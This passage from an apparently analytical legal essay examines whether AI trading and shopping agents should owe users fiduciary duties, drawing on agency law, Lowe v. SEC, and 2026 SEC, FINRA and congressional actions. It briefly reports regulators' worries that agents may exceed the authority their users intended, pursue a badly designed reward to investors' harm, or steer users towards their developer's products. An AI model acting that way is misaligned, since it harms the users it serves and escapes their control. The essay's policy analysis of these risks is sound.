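The same year, in *Algorithms & Fiduciaries*, John Lightbourne also raised the problem of how to divide liability when a machine-learning system acts autonomously and falls short of the fiduciary standard. This problem was largely theoretical for robo-advisers that ran on fixed rules, but it is now practical for AI agents because the company that trained the model is often not the one that offers it to the user.

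Solowey's spring 2023 essay gives three reasons why robo-adviser rules suit language models poorly. Users decide what a general model is for, often mid-conversation. Agents split a goal into subtasks and hand them to other copies of a model, so it is hard to say which piece of software is the adviser. And capable models that anyone can download will be everywhere, so registering each one in advance would be futile.

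Solowey would rely instead on the common law of agency, under which courts decide case by case what one person owes another. A court would ask whether the developer's words and conduct would have led a reasonable user to believe the model was meant to give investment advice. A developer that advertised the model as an adviser could be liable, while one that labelled it an experiment probably wouldn't be unless it had been negligent. If the developer isn't liable, Solowey suggests, the model itself could owe the user a fiduciary duty. He concedes that recovering money from a model is nearly impossible at present, but thinks a user might be able to undo trades it made in breach of that duty.

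Solowey was right that registering every copy of a model makes no sense. But regulators can regulate the companies that sell agents to the public without registering models, and most of those companies are easy to find. His test also gives companies a reason to add disclaimers. A company could build a trading agent, advertise its convenience, and add a line saying that its output isn't advice. Judges would then have to decide how far a reasonable user would believe that line.

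### A duty for developers and deployers

Genasci Smith and colleagues also start from agency law but reach a different conclusion. They argue that the duty can't fall on software, which is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. They doubt that the common law would impose it on companies either, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, and a user doesn't control a developer. Congress or a regulator would therefore have to create the duty. It would apply to the developers that train the models and the deployers that turn them into services, and would include at least four obligations:

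- They disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They don't let the agent steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use.
- They get her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

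The duty would cover only what an agent does with authority the user has delegated, and would apply first in sectors such as finance and health care. It is modeled on the pension law ERISA, which treats a company as a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. This answers part of Solowey's objection, because the duty depends on what the agent does, not on what kind of software it is.

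The proposal's requirement of consent for each high-stakes action would conflict with the discretionary mandate that makes a robo-adviser useful. If a client had to approve every rebalancing, she might ignore the request during a crash, when rebalancing matters most. It would be better for the client to approve the limits of the agent's authority, with separate consent required only before the agent exceeds them.

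The proposal is also mainly about loyalty. None of the four obligations requires a company to check whether an old instruction still reflects what the user wants. An agent with no conflicts of interest could keep Ruth's portfolio at 90 percent stocks for years after her divorce without breaching any of them. For agents that act over long periods, a law would need to add a duty to update what the company knows about the user. That duty would need to increase with the agent's authority and with how long the agent holds it.

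A law would also have to divide responsibility between developer and deployer. The simplest approach is to hold each company responsible for what it controls. An app company that accepts commissions and tells the agent to favor certain shops should answer for doing so. If the model favors its developer's products because of how it was trained, the developer should be responsible. Where neither company can show which of them caused the problem, making both liable would spare the user from having to find out and give them a reason to keep good logs. This would still leave a gap for free software that a user downloads and runs herself, since there may be no company to hold responsible.

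### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

Lina Khan and David Pozen raise a more basic objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, a 2019 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. It responds to the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who had proposed fiduciary duties for companies that hold large amounts of personal data. Directors of an American company already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that a company that makes its money from targeted advertising can't be loyal to its users without acting against its shareholders.

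Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders have always operated within the law. A company must obey safety rules even if its shareholders would earn more from breaking them, and a duty to users would be another such limit. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that finance and health care already combine duties to shareholders with duties to clients and patients, which sometimes come first.

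Schwab is evidence for both sides. It has shareholders, and its robo-adviser owed clients a fiduciary duty, so a company can legally have both. But Schwab set the amount of cash in clients' accounts according to what it wanted to earn. The duty didn't prevent that, although it gave the SEC grounds to recover money for clients.

Khan and Pozen's objection is strongest when a company makes its money from the conflict of interest. An adviser that charges clients a fee can serve them loyally and still make a profit, but a free shopping agent funded by commissions would need a new source of income. This may be a reason to adopt the duty, but legislators should recognize that they would be banning a business model, not just asking companies to behave better.

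Khan and Pozen also worry that fiduciary language could distract lawmakers from structural remedies such as antitrust law. That concern seems fair. If one company owns both the shop and the agent, a rule separating the two might protect users more reliably than a duty not to favor its own shop.

### Personal advice and published advice

Part of the boundary already exists in American investment law. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court heard the case of Christopher Lowe, who published investment newsletters. The SEC had revoked his firm's registration as an adviser after his convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing, and the SEC tried to stop him.

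The Court ruled for Lowe. The Advisers Act excludes genuine publications "of general and regular circulation", and the Court concluded that Congress meant to regulate advice tailored to a particular client. Lowe's subscribers all received the same newsletter, so he was not an adviser as long as his communications with them stayed impersonal.

An AI-written newsletter that goes to every subscriber could qualify for the same exclusion. An agent that reads Ruth's holdings and tells her to sell a fund gives the kind of personal advice that the Court distinguished from Lowe's newsletters. If it places the trade, it also exercises discretion over her account.

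A company that doesn't qualify as a publisher is an adviser under the Act only if it is in the business of advising others about securities and receives compensation for it. When a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account, several parties could be the adviser, and each has an argument that it isn't.

| Party | Why it might be the adviser | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The brokerage | It provides the account, and sometimes the app where the customer instructs the agent | It says that it doesn't recommend or supervise the agent, and the Act exempts brokers whose advice is incidental to their trading business |
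| The model's developer | Its model produces personal advice, and the customer pays to use it | It sells a general tool and may not know that she trades with it |
| A company that builds a trading agent on the model | It sells investment help as its business | It may say that it only supplies software and that she makes the decisions |
| The customer | She wrote the instructions and can stop the agent | She may be using it because she can't judge investments herself |

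The company that sells a trading agent looks like the clearest candidate for coverage by the Act. SEC staff have long interpreted the Act broadly, and in a 1987 release they applied it to financial planners and pension consultants who gave investment advice as only one part of a wider service. The brokerage's position depends on how much of the agent it provides. A customer who writes her own program and connects it to Robinhood is using an outside tool. In the version Robinhood launched in September, the company itself offers a choice of models, which makes it harder to describe the agent as someone else's product.

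### Regulators' positions in 2026

Foster and Sherman put these questions to the SEC on June 23, 2026, in a letter to its chairman, Paul Atkins. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight signatories, all Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. They noted that brokerages disclaim any control over the agents and don't vouch for the suitability of their output. Among their 13 questions, they asked:

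- when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser
- whether agents, or the people who control them, must act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts
- whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the brokerage's own obligations
- whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress

They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in the conflict rule it withdrew in 2025, and asked for answers by July 31. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response by August 13.

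The SEC's other statements in 2026 mostly concern firms that already owe a fiduciary duty. Brian Daly, who directs its Division of Investment Management, said in January that advisers could use AI to help them vote clients' shares. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports his warning that models able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment. A Loop that trades while the customer sleeps does roughly what he warned against, but she sets it up herself, and he was addressing advisers.

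In a February speech, Daly asked the industry how securities law should treat AI, according to Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026). One question was whether an AI model would itself have to register as an adviser. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026) shows that he was discussing fund managers' use of AI, including in their disclosures to investors, so even a clear answer might not cover a general agent that a customer brings to her account. By October he was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That is reasonable advice for a registered firm, which already knows its duties, but it doesn't help a developer that is unsure whether it has any.

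Atkins appears to favor flexibility. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he recalls that in the 1990s the SEC dealt with electronic trading systems through individual letters for several years before then-chairman Arthur Levitt decided that they needed more flexible regulation. The SEC also scheduled a roundtable on AI for November 9. Alois's *SEC And AI* (2026) lists the planned topics as how firms use the technology, its risks and costs, and how the SEC could support it.

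In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns brokers that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and reach decisions through steps that are hard to audit. It also warns that a badly designed reward function could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. FINRA suggests that firms track what their agents do and decide where a person must stay involved. These are the right concerns for a long-running agent, but FINRA can address them only to its member firms, which generally don't include AI developers.

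In Britain, the FCA began the Mills Review in January 2026 to study how AI could change retail financial services over the long term. Its subjects include AI systems that act more autonomously and how regulation may have to change.

Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June, and it was still a discussion draft as of August. The bill would require providers of AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, and would bar them from letting an agent benefit its provider "to the detriment of the user". This ban is close to a duty of loyalty, and it would apply to shopping and travel as well as investments. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the draft directs the government's standards institute to develop ways of verifying what an agent has authority to do, but doesn't require registered companies to adopt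 them.

The history of the Advisers Act suggests that extending these duties to AI agents could take a long time. As Ji recounts, the head of the investment advisers' association told senators in 1940 that "ours is a new profession" and asked them to hold off on further regulation. Congress passed a law that did little more than require advisers to register and prohibit fraud. The Supreme Court did not find a fiduciary duty in it until 1963. If the law on AI agents developed at the same pace, a person could rely on one for 23 years before knowing what its maker owed them.
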